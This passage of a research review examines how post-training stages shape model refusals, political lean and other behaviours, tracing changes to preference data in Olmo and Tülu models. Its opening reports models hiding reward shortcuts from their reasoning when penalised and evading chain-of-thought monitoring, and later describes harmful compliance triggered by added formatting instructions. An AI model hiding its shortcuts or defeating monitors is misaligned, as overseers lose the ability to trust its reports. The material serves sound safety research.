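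If those percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took before the penalty, it discussed about 89 and hid 11. Afterwards it would have taken about 55, discussing 35 and hiding 20. The total would have fallen by nearly half, while the number of hidden shortcuts rose by more than three quarters. The penalty would then have made the model better behaved but less candid, and no single score could show both changes.

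Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy keeps the reasoning useful for monitoring but doesn't guarantee it is complete. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, notes that the model's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, with some loss of performance on hard tasks.

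Olmo 3's DPO stage may have had a milder version of the same effect. The DPO pairs for the Think model include written reasoning, so this stage trains the reasoning directly, whereas RLVR mostly scores the result. After DPO, Olmo 3 made fewer remarks about being tested and was less open about following hints. Nobody has yet shown that training on the reasoning text caused either change, but researchers could test this directly by using Ai2's published data and code to repeat DPO on the same pairs with the reasoning left out of the objective.

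Such a test would have to measure how often a model mentions an influence separately from how often that influence changes its behaviour. Researchers can find out whether a hint affects the answers by comparing them with and without the hint, whether or not the reasoning mentions it. They can then count the answers that follow the hint openly and those that follow it silently, each as a share of all answers, so that a fall in one is not mistaken for a rise in the other. To study the effect of suspecting a test, they can give the model the same request in a realistic setting and in an obvious test, and compare how often it refuses, even when it says nothing about being tested.

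## Tracing a change to particular training examples

Comparing checkpoints can show that DPO made a model more willing to answer harmful requests, but not which preference pairs caused the change. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 7B on 378,341 pairs. If a few thousand pairs account for the change, a developer can correct those and keep the rest. But if the change comes from small contributions across the whole dataset, it may not be possible to explain it much more precisely than by naming the stage.

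Tracing a change to particular examples depends on the developer releasing the training data. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) post-trained the Olmo 3 7B base model, holding back some examples at every stage. They then tested 12 methods for telling from the model alone whether it had trained on a given example. The best method averaged 0.529 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

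### From counting phrases to retraining

The easiest method is to count phrases, as Šekrst did for stock denials. A count shows how common a phrase is in the data, but it misses paraphrases and doesn't show whether the phrase affected the model.

To find similar training examples, including paraphrases, a researcher can compare texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, or have another language model read and grade every example. Both approaches miss examples that affect a behaviour without resembling it. For example, *Where do LLM values come from* reports that training an Olmo model on buggy code weakened some of its safety-related values. The embeddings reflected only ordinary programming questions and did not predict the shift, but the model's own activations predicted it moderately well.

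Gradient and activation methods use the model itself to rank training examples. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the weights. If it points the same way as the gradient for the unwanted behaviour, the example probably promotes that behaviour. Activation methods compare the model's internal activity instead, which takes less computation. Both kinds of ranking are predictions, and some example will always rank first, even if no single example matters much.

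Rankings also don't show how examples with opposing effects compete. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that DPO taught Olmo 3 7B to go along with a user's delusions. The highest-ranked preference pair favoured answering over refusing and the lowest-ranked favoured refusing, but the ranking doesn't explain why the first kind had the stronger overall effect.

Retraining the model with the examples removed or reversed gives the strongest evidence, because it measures their effect directly. This test needs a comparison run that removes or reverses the same number of randomly chosen examples, since any change to the data will alter the model a little. The test can still miss a cause, because if 10,000 examples all teach the same habit, removing half of them may leave the habit intact even though every one contributed.

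### A failure that DPO introduced in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a change in OLMo 2 7B's refusals to training data, then retrained the model. The SFT checkpoint refused nearly every harmful request in their test. The DPO checkpoint also usually refused harmful requests on their own, but it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They sampled 100 answers to each of 120 requests with such an instruction, and 7.63 per cent of the answers were harmful. The figure for the 32B model was 25 per cent. Standard safety tests would miss this because they present harmful requests without the extra instruction.

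Xiao and Aranguri found this failure without looking for it. They took random samples of real user prompts and of preference pairs, scored how well each pair matched the change in the model's answer to each prompt, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar scores. One group of pairs was associated with more bold type, another with longer replies to greetings, and a third with compliance with harmful requests. Direct measurements also confirmed the first two changes. The DPO checkpoint used about six times as much bold type as the SFT checkpoint, and its replies to greetings averaged 34 tokens instead of 20.

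The score compares two differences between activations, both measured in the SFT checkpoint:

$$v_{\text{beh}} = \bar a(x, y_{\text{DPO}}) - \bar a(x, y_{\text{SFT}}), \qquad v_d = \bar a(x_d, y_c) - \bar a(x_d, y_r)$$

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{beh}} \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_{\text{beh}}\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

Here $\bar a(x, y)$ is the average activation over the tokens of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The behaviour vector $v_{\text{beh}}$ is the difference in $\bar a$ between the two checkpoints' answers to the same test prompt. The datapoint vector $v_d$ is the difference in $\bar a$ between the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ in training pair $d$. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is high when the pair pushes the model in the direction its behaviour changed.

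Suppose activations had only two numbers. The SFT checkpoint's refusal averages (1, 3) and the DPO checkpoint's harmful answer averages (4, 2), so the behaviour vector is (3, −1). In one training pair the chosen answer averages (4, 1) and the rejected one (2, 3), which gives a datapoint vector of (2, −2). The score is (3 × 2 + 1 × 2) / (√10 × √8), or 0.89, so this pair probably encourages the harmful answer. With its labels swapped, the pair would score −0.89. A pair with a datapoint vector of (1, 3) would score 0.

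Cosine similarity ignores the size of a difference, so a pair whose answers barely differ can rank as high as one whose answers differ greatly.

To get a reliable behaviour vector, Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept 150 that drew harmful answers only from the DPO checkpoint and only with the added instruction, then averaged the vectors for these requests. Adding the average to the SFT checkpoint's activations raised its rate of harmful answers from 0 to 29 per cent with the instruction, but hardly changed the rate without it. The vector therefore seems to capture this particular failure rather than harmfulness in general.

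The top-ranked pairs commonly had a harmful request as the prompt, a chosen answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused. Ai2 had built the pairs much as it did for Tülu 3. It collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, so a harmful answer could be chosen over a refusal if it got the highest grade.

Xiao and Aranguri call these pairs mislabelled, which is fair for dangerous requests but debatable for milder ones. In one of their high-scoring examples, the preferred response is a comic insult and the rejected one is a refusal, and some developers would also choose the insult.

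### Retraining without the suspect pairs

Xiao and Aranguri ranked the whole dataset in three ways: by activation score, by gradients, and by a model judge's rating of how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. They then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, either leaving out the top-ranked pairs or reversing their labels. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, which was 7.63% with the original data.

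| How they picked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 reversed | 12,000 reversed | 30,000 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores, about 8 per cent of the data, cut harmful answers by 63 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs cut them by only 13 per cent.

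Reversing the labels of the same 30,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 78 per cent, but this overstates the method's effect, because reversing random pairs also cut them by 35 per cent. Reversed pairs counteract the rest of the data, so the model probably stays closer to the SFT checkpoint, which almost never gave these answers. Reversing the top-ranked pairs led to about two thirds fewer harmful answers than reversing random pairs.

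These results are good evidence that the top-ranked pairs helped to cause the failure, but weaker evidence that activations are the best way to find such pairs. The published margins of error cover the choice of test prompts but not chance differences between training runs, and the three runs with random removals ranged from 6.67 to 8.18 per cent. The gap between activations and the toxicity judge at 30,000 removals (2.86 and 3.61 per cent) is smaller than that range. With only 3,000 pairs removed, the other two methods did better than activations.

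Ranking with activations did cost much less. Scoring every pair took 12 hours on one H100, or about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. These figures leave out the cost of making the behaviour vector, for which the two checkpoints answered all 8,000 requests 100 times each, with and without the added instruction, giving 3.2 million answers in total. The gradient method used the same 150 selected prompts, but the toxicity judge needed neither the prompts nor the answers.

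Removing the 30,000 pairs had little effect on the model's other abilities. Its score on the GSM8K maths test was 72.5 per cent with the original data and 72.9 per cent after the removal. Reversing the pairs lowered the score to 68.2 per cent and raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 6.8 to 11.2 per cent. Reversing random pairs had almost the same effect (68.5 per cent on GSM8K and 10.8 per cent refusals), so the damage probably came from the number of reversed labels rather than the choice of pairs.

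The largest reduction, 85 per cent, came from removing every pair that included an answer from any of four source models, among them GPT-4o and two versions of InternLM. These four models wrote more than 92,000 of the chosen answers, about a quarter of the total. Without a run that removes the same number of pairs at random, it is hard to say how much of the reduction is due to these particular models.

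### Goodfire's work on Olmo 3's preference data

Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, later studied Dolci, Ai2's data for Olmo 3. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before running DPO, what Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs would teach a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into tens of thousands of features. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusal or bold type.

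They grouped related features into clusters and measured, for every pair, which answer expressed each cluster more:

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g} > \tau\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g} > \tau\}\Big)$$

$R_m$ is a cluster of features, and $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are how often feature $g$ is active in the chosen and rejected answers of pair $i$. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.01. A feature counts as +1 if it passes the threshold only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. If a refusal cluster has four features, three active only in the rejected answer and one active in both, then $u$ is −0.75. Bhalla and colleagues compared the average of $u$ within a group of similar pairs with that over the remaining pairs, which cancels out general differences, such as chosen answers being longer.

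The predictions were tested by training Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's SFT data and then on Dolci. They accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much different features changed. A second version, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58 per cent.

The analysis found pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, as in OLMo 2. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the research, adds that many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. After DPO, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and two Llama models all refused fewer harmful requests, and fewer harmless ones, than their SFT checkpoints. DPO therefore corrected some over-refusal but also weakened the safeguards, much as it seems to have done in Tülu 3.

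Xiao and Aranguri had already seen signs of this in Olmo 3 7B. On one group of role-play prompts, harmful answers rose from 39.3 per cent after SFT to 70.0 per cent after DPO. They chose those prompts because the model's answers to them had changed, so the size of the rise isn't typical.

Bhalla and colleagues then repeated DPO with several corrections. The one that worked most consistently changed the reward instead of the data:

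$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward for answer $y$, $s$ measures how strongly the answer expresses an unwanted concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A large enough $\lambda$ can teach a model the opposite behavior, whereas removing pairs can only stop it from learning the unwanted one. With this correction, the models refused more harmful requests and kept much of the accuracy they had gained from DPO. Ai2 (2026) rightly claims only that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to examples in Dolci.

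The corrections worked less well for behaviors tied to particular prompts. DPO had made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to flatter users who asked dubious physics questions, write an odd genre of fan fiction, name the benchmark a question came from, and invent web links on sensitive topics. The best correction reduced all four behaviors on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. On general tests of sycophancy, the SFT checkpoint already scored high, and DPO changed the score little.

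The fan fiction persisted even after Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the DPO pairs that matched it. They found a larger group of similar examples in the SFT data and suggest that the remaining DPO pairs strengthened a tendency the model already had.

### Behaviours that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had the same difficulty on a larger scale. They trained the mid-trained Olmo 3 7B on a shortened version of Think SFT with about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples for each behaviour using a model judge, activations, gradients and a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations), then removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained the model. This worked clearly better than removing random examples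 for refusal, but no better for most of the other behaviours.

Rosser and Lee's model judge did work when the cause was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model misbehave on other subjects too, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The 6,000 examples the judge ranked highest included 97.3 per cent of the bad ones, and removing those 6,000 cut misaligned answers from 18.7 per cent to zero. Removing the 6,000 ranked highest by gradients cut misaligned answers only to 12.2 per cent, hardly better than the 13.9 per cent after random removal.

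Training on only coding problems also produced the liberal lean and the both-sides answers, but not refusals. The model began to refuse only after Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding problems. They suggest that mid-training had already given the model an assistant character, including its political habits, and that almost any SFT data brings it out.

The explanation fits what Ai2 put into mid-training, but the experiment was small. It used 1 per cent of the SFT data and trained only a limited set of added weights. About half of the resulting model's answers were usable as assistant responses, compared with 98 per cent for Ai2's own SFT checkpoint. Particular examples may matter more in the full SFT stage.

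Some effects of DPO also seem to come from the data as a whole. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 5,000 randomly selected pairs taught Olmo 3.1 to report injected thoughts, with at least as large an effect as Ai2's full DPO stage. *Where do LLM values come from* predicted changes in models' values from the average of a dataset, and averaging only 1 per cent of the examples gave similar predictions. In both cases, a search for a few responsible examples would probably have failed.

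### Counting differences within pairs

Researchers can test whether DPO taught a model to deny having feelings, or to stay neutral on politics, by checking the training data before retraining anything. DPO learns from the contrast between a chosen and a rejected answer, so the relevant figure is how often the two differ on the behaviour.

To trace denials, a researcher would collect the preference pairs whose prompts ask about the model's inner life. A judge who doesn't know which answer was preferred would then label each answer as a denial or not. This invented example has 1,000 pairs.

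| | Rejected answer is a denial | Rejected answer is not |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is a denial | 700 | 90 |
| Chosen answer is not | 30 | 180 |

The two answers match in 880 pairs, which leaves 120 that matter. With $n_c$ for the pairs in which only the chosen answer is a denial, $n_r$ for those in which only the rejected answer is, and $N$ for all pairs, the useful quantities are

$$\text{contrast} = \frac{n_c + n_r}{N}, \qquad \text{net} = \frac{n_c - n_r}{N}, \qquad z = \frac{n_c - n_r}{\sqrt{n_c + n_r}}$$

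The contrast is 12 per cent and the net preference for denial is 6 per cent. If preference were unrelated to denial, the 120 pairs would split roughly evenly, and $z$ would usually lie between −2 and 2. Here $z$ is 5.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Counting refusals separately among the chosen and rejected answers would give the same net figure, but it wouldn't show how often the two answers in a pair differ. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that 72 to 73 per cent of both the chosen and the rejected answers in its preference data were refusals. The two answers in each pair may nearly always have matched, in which case DPO would teach little about refusing. But the same totals could also come from many pairs that favour refusal on some topics and as many that favour compliance on others, and a model could learn both. Breaking the count down by topic would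 tell these cases apart.

Counting neutrality would work the same way, with a judge labelling answers to political questions as neutral or one-sided. This count is a simpler version of the value gap, which Bhatia and colleagues measured on two other preference datasets.

Nobody seems to have published such a count for denials or political neutrality in Ai2's preference data. Šekrst counted phrases but combined the chosen and rejected answers. Goodfire has come closest, because $u$ makes the same kind of comparison with a model's features, and Goodfire's online viewer shows these differences for clusters of Dolci pairs. But a cluster of features may not correspond neatly to denying feelings or declining to take sides.

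At the rate Šekrst found, "I don't have feelings" occurs only about 100 times in OLMo 2's preference data, so one person could sort the examples by hand as a first attempt. Finding the same claim in other wordings would require a model judge.

If denials were no more common among the chosen answers than the rejected ones, DPO could not have strengthened them by directly training the model to prefer them, and some other difference between the answers would have to explain the change. If they were more common, the claim would still need to be tested by retraining, because Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make an answer less likely even when it is the chosen one. The most informative test would swap the chosen and rejected answers only in pairs that differ on denial, then compare the result with swapping them in the same number of random pairs.

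## Order, training history and chance

Retraining takes time and computing power, so many claims about training stages rest on released checkpoints alone. When a behaviour changes between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, researchers usually conclude that DPO causes the change.

In a narrow sense this is correct. If the developer trained the second checkpoint from the first, only the DPO run altered the weights in between, so that run produced the change (measurement error aside). But people usually mean that DPO would do the same to other models, and this needs four further assumptions:

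1. Only the training method changed between the two checkpoints.
2. The order of the stages does not matter.
3. The starting point does not matter, so another model would respond in the same way.
4. Another run of the same recipe would give the same result.

Researchers have tested all four, and each fails in at least some cases.

### Separating the method from the data

A released DPO stage differs from the SFT stage before it in data and amount of training as well as method. Tülu 3 8B was trained on 939,344 example answers in SFT and 271,409 preference pairs in DPO. About half of those pairs reused SFT prompts and the rest used other prompts. A pool of different models wrote most of the answers in the pairs. A fall in refusals after DPO could come from the new text or the amount of training as easily as from the DPO objective.

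To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers have to train the same checkpoint on the same data with different methods. Lambert and colleagues did this when they chose Tülu 3's recipe. They trained an early SFT checkpoint, which had an average benchmark score of 55.7, on the UltraFeedback pairs.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
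| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Standard DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-corrected DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

The settings mattered more than the choice of method. The best scores of the four methods differ by at most 4.4 points, while the scores for length-corrected DPO alone span 10.5 points. With the other settings equal, one pass through the pairs gave 57.3 and three passes gave 53.4, so the amount of training decided whether DPO improved the model or made it worse. These are benchmark scores from single runs, but nothing suggests that refusals or opinions depend less on the settings. Unequal learning rates also confound Bhatia and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO and SimPO.

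The opposite comparison keeps the method and changes the data, as Blank and colleagues did when they ran DPO on Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint with Olmo 3's preference pairs. Neither comparison is enough alone, because an effect may depend on the combination of method and data.

### Changing the order of the stages

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the training methods and their order while keeping the prompts and the number of examples fixed. They used multiple-choice survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. For each pair of groups, they made 11 opinion mixtures, raising the share of the first group's answer from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. This share set how often that answer was the example in SFT, the chosen answer in DPO, or the rewarded answer in GRPO.

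Three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) were trained along five paths. Every path began with SFT. Only the last stage used an uneven mixture, so most models reached it with little preference for either group.

Two scores describe the result:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}, \qquad \mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \mathrm{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

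Here $p$ is the first group's share of the mixture, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of answers that match each group's majority. The agreement score is 0.5 for a model that matches both groups equally often. The amplification score is positive if the model is more one-sided than its data.

After SFT on 60 per cent Democratic answers, Llama's agreement score was 0.72, which would be the score if 72 of 100 answers matched the Democratic majority and 28 matched the Republican one. The amplification was therefore 0.12 (0.72 − 0.60). On the path through SFT, DPO and then GRPO, a last stage with 80 per cent Democratic answers gave an agreement score of 0.74 and an amplification of −0.06. The two models lean almost equally far despite very different mixtures in their last stages, so a finished model's lean is a poor guide to how one-sided its training data were.

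Some of the amplification comes from counting only the model's most probable answer. A model that had learned to give the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would score 1, because that answer would always be the most probable. Scoring the full probabilities instead reduced the amplification, most of all for SFT, but did not eliminate it.

The table shows the amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs of groups, for questions that the training data covered in different words.

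| Path | All three models | OLMo 2 7B | Lowest and highest of nine results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 16.0 | 13.2 and 17.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 16.5 | 13.6 and 18.0 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 and 15.2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.2 and 8.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | 12.8 | −5.7 and 17.6 |

The path that ended in DPO amplified more than the path that ended in GRPO in eight of the nine combinations of model and group pair. But swapping the two methods also changed which one received the uneven mixture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

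The two paths that end in GRPO give a cleaner comparison, because they differ only in whether a DPO stage on evenly mixed data came first. The extra stage reduced amplification in all six results for Llama and OLMo 2, and most of these reductions were large. It increased amplification in all three results for Qwen, but these increases are small enough to be chance. An earlier stage that taught no overall preference could still change what a later stage did.

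Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model's answers to the same prompt so similar that GRPO, which trains the model by comparing those answers, has few differences to use. If a model gives one answer 99 per cent of the time, all eight answers in a group will match in 92 per cent of groups (0.99 to the power of 8), and those groups provide no training signal.

### Resetting an earlier preference

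In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama, ranging from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, and then trained each one further. A second round of SFT could bring any of them to equal agreement with the two parties, using a new mixture that was between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic. DPO kept much more of the old preference. An evenly mixed set of pairs left the models close to where they started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement.

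The training objectives themselves predict this difference. Suppose a question has two answers and the model favours the first with odds $o$. If training continued until each objective reached its best value, the new odds would be

$$o_{\text{SFT}} = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad o_{\text{DPO}} = o\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is now the share of examples that favour the first answer and $\beta$ is DPO's setting for staying close to the starting model. The old odds do not appear in the SFT formula. DPO multiplies them by a factor that equals 1 when the examples are evenly split. A model that starts at 9 to 1 would therefore end at even odds after SFT on an even mixture and stay at 9 to 1 after DPO.

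Real training stops well before this ideal point. The SFT runs also had a learning rate 40 times that of the DPO runs, which may explain some of SFT's ability to reset a preference. Repeating the second SFT stage at DPO's learning rate would show how much of the effect comes from the higher rate.

Paths with both DPO and GRPO after SFT were the hardest to correct. When GRPO came last, 8 of the 11 OLMo 2 versions did not reach equal agreement under any final mixture. When DPO came last, all 11 reached it under at least one. Order had the opposite effect for Qwen, with 5 failures when GRPO came last and 7 when DPO did. This makes it hard to state a general rule about which order preserves old preferences.

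Written reasoning reduced amplification. When the models learned and answered with a chain of reasoning before each choice, they still acquired the preference, but their agreement scores roughly followed the mixture.

These preferences can't safely be treated as opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too. The models seem to have learned partly to favour certain option numbers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training stages combine than about how a model comes to hold a political view.

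### Two models that behave alike

Lu and colleagues showed that two checkpoints with the same score on every test can still respond differently to the same training. They took an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint trained on 49 billion tokens and continued training six copies of it, each on 500 million tokens from a different source: two kinds of filtered web text, mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and values, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback.

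The safety-text branch refused slightly fewer harmful requests than the web-text branch after SFT, but clearly more after DPO (64.2 per cent compared with 57.3).

| Refusals lost during DPO (percentage points) | Web-text branch | Safety-text branch |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The averages come from three seeds, and the gap of 8.2 points has a standard deviation of only 0.9. In a check with one seed, DPO moved the weights of both branches by almost the same amount, so a smaller change to the safety-text branch does not explain the gap.

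Extra training explains only part of the result. A model without the additional 500 million tokens lost 37.8 points, so even ordinary web text helped a little. Most other sources gave no consistent protection beyond what ordinary web text gave, including the text about norms, which contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text.

The position of the safety text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and web text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the branch trained on the safety text last, and by 35.9 points in the branch trained on it first.

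The effect also appeared with GRPO. When the SFT checkpoints were trained with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 points in the safety-text branch. The safety-text branch also did better when the DPO experiment was repeated on Pythia 1B.

The protection nearly vanished when the final window was a tiny share of the model's earlier training. After 49 billion tokens, the window equalled about 1 per cent of earlier training, and safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal. The figure differs slightly from the one given above because this comparison kept test prompts that overlap with the safety text. After 504 billion tokens, the share was 0.1 per cent and safety text preserved 3.0 points, which could be chance. After 4 trillion tokens, close to the end of OLMo 2's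 pretraining, the share was about 0.01 per cent and safety text preserved roughly half a point.

A few hundred million tokens at the end of a modern pretraining run would therefore probably matter little. But Olmo 3's mid-training mix equals about 1.7 per cent of its pretraining text, which is more than the share that had a clear effect here. The contents of that mix could plausibly affect how the model responds to DPO, though nobody has tested this at that scale.

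The result may also be narrower than a general claim that training history matters. The safety-text branch kept more refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so it did not become better at distinguishing them. Lu and colleagues also tested sycophancy and various stated values, and found no between-branch difference that persisted when the scoring method changed.

### Other evidence about starting points

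Work on reasoning skills gives similar results. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, prepared a small Qwen 3 model in different ways, then trained it to match a larger model on answers the small model had written. The version prepared with RLVR started out stronger than the one prepared with SFT but ended up weaker. The further training lowered its score on maths and science from 38.5 to 28.4 per cent, while the same training improved the SFT version.

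*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compared the influence of the base model with that of the SFT data, using a design called cross-tuning. The researchers trained OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B separately on each model's instruction data, and repeated all four combinations with three seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when a question describes the same treatment by its survival rate or its death rate.

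The models' biases were more similar when they shared a base model than when they shared instruction data. A standard clustering measure, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by base model and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. Both figures are low, so "mainly shaped by pretraining" means only that one weak pattern was stronger than another. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture and size, so the result does not isolate the effect of pretraining data. But the design is good because it can show the effects of both the base model and the instruction data in one experiment.

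A model can pick up opinions from another model that wrote its training data. Liu and colleagues had opinionated versions of Llama answer ordinary questions on maths, general knowledge and common sense, then trained OLMo 2 1B on those answers. When the Llama version favoured one group, the OLMo model trained on its answers agreed with that group 5.6 points more than when the Llama version favoured the other group, although the training data contained no opinion questions. Other companies' models wrote most of Olmo 3's SFT answers, so a search of that data for political text could miss a political influence.

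### Repeating the same training

Error bars on a refusal rate normally show how much it might change with different test questions or sampled answers, but not how much it would change if the developer trained the model again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with new seeds and found that training variance was about twice as large as sampling variance. The true standard error would therefore be about 1.7 times the usual one, which includes only sampling variance.

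*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on how chance affects refusals. The team used a public collection of one-billion-parameter base models, with three models trained on each of 25 pretraining datasets (or "data recipes"). The three models for each dataset differ only in their seed. The team then post-trained every base model twice on Tülu 3's SFT data and OLMo 2's preference pairs, with the examples in a different order each time. Each of the resulting 150 models answered every harmful prompt 20 times.

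For each pair of models, they correlated the refusal rates on individual prompts and corrected for the noise of having only 20 answers.

| Relationship between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining data and seed, but a separate run | 0.844 |
| Same pretraining data, different seed | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data | 0.779 |

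Repeating post-training on the same base model gave almost the same pattern of refusals, but repeating pretraining did not, even with identical data. Changing the pretraining data as well made surprisingly little further difference. Fixing the random seed is not enough to reproduce the pattern either, as the second row shows for one of the 25 datasets. Tiny differences in how GPUs calculate seem to make otherwise identical runs diverge.

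Pretraining data accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in overall refusal rate across models, the particular pretraining run for 32 per cent and the post-training seed for 19 per cent. These shares are rough (the 95 per cent interval for data runs from 12 to 70 per cent), but data clearly matters more for how often a model refuses than for which requests it refuses. Two models could each refuse half of all requests and still differ in whether they refuse many of them.

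Chance variation was large enough to mislead simple comparisons. Estimating a pretraining dataset's average rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between datasets. Comparing two datasets by testing one model from each would have ranked them in the wrong order 23.4 per cent of the time. Using three base models per dataset reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

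If the variance shares apply to that error of 3.44 points, a new post-training seed typically moves the overall rate by about 2.1 points and a new pretraining run by about 2.7. Tülu 3 8B's average safety score fell by 1.7 points at RLVR, which is less than either. The comparison is rough because the models and test prompts differ, but a change of that size is weak evidence that RLVR affects refusals in general.

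Released checkpoints are not always typical runs, either. Ai2 trained Tülu 3's SFT model with several seeds and released the best one.

### What one released lineage can show

Studying one lineage can show how a particular model changed at each stage, within the limits of the measurements. It can also disprove a general claim. For example, a single base model that often refuses harmful requests shows that refusal does not always originate in SFT.

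It cannot show which part of a stage was responsible. With the data and code, researchers can find out by repeating the stage from the released checkpoint, as they did with OLMo 2's preference pairs. But every repeat starts from the same pretraining run. Chang and colleagues' figures suggest that the repeats will agree closely, and researchers could easily mistake this agreement for evidence about other models.

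Comparing several released lineages helps show whether a finding is general. If the same change appears in models that differ in size, developer and data, it probably does not depend on the details of any one recipe. For example, Plisiecki and colleagues found that warmth scores rose across developers. The cause remains uncertain, however, because all those developers may have used similar example answers.

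### The smallest adequate experiment

An adequate test of the claim that DPO, as a method, makes models refuse less needs at least two methods, two datasets and two pretraining runs.

An experiment could start with three base models, pretrained separately on the same data, and give them all the same SFT. The researchers would then train four versions from each SFT checkpoint, all for the same number of steps. Two would use the original preference pairs, one with DPO and one by imitating the chosen answers. The other two would use the same methods on an equal number of comparison pairs, in which the chosen and rejected answers either both refuse or both comply. The table shows invented average changes in the refusal rate.

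| Change in refusals (percentage points) | Original pairs | Comparison pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −21 | −3 |
| Imitating the chosen answers | −6 | −2 |

DPO lowers refusals by 15 points more than imitation does with the original pairs, but by only 1 point more with the comparison pairs. The other 14 points depend on combining DPO with pairs that favour compliance, so they can't be attributed to DPO or the data alone. A released pipeline provides only the −21 figure.

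The experiment has 12 final runs, and it is better to spread them over three base models than to repeat them with three seeds on one. With $B$ base models and $K$ post-training seeds for each, the standard error of an average refusal rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{BK}}$$

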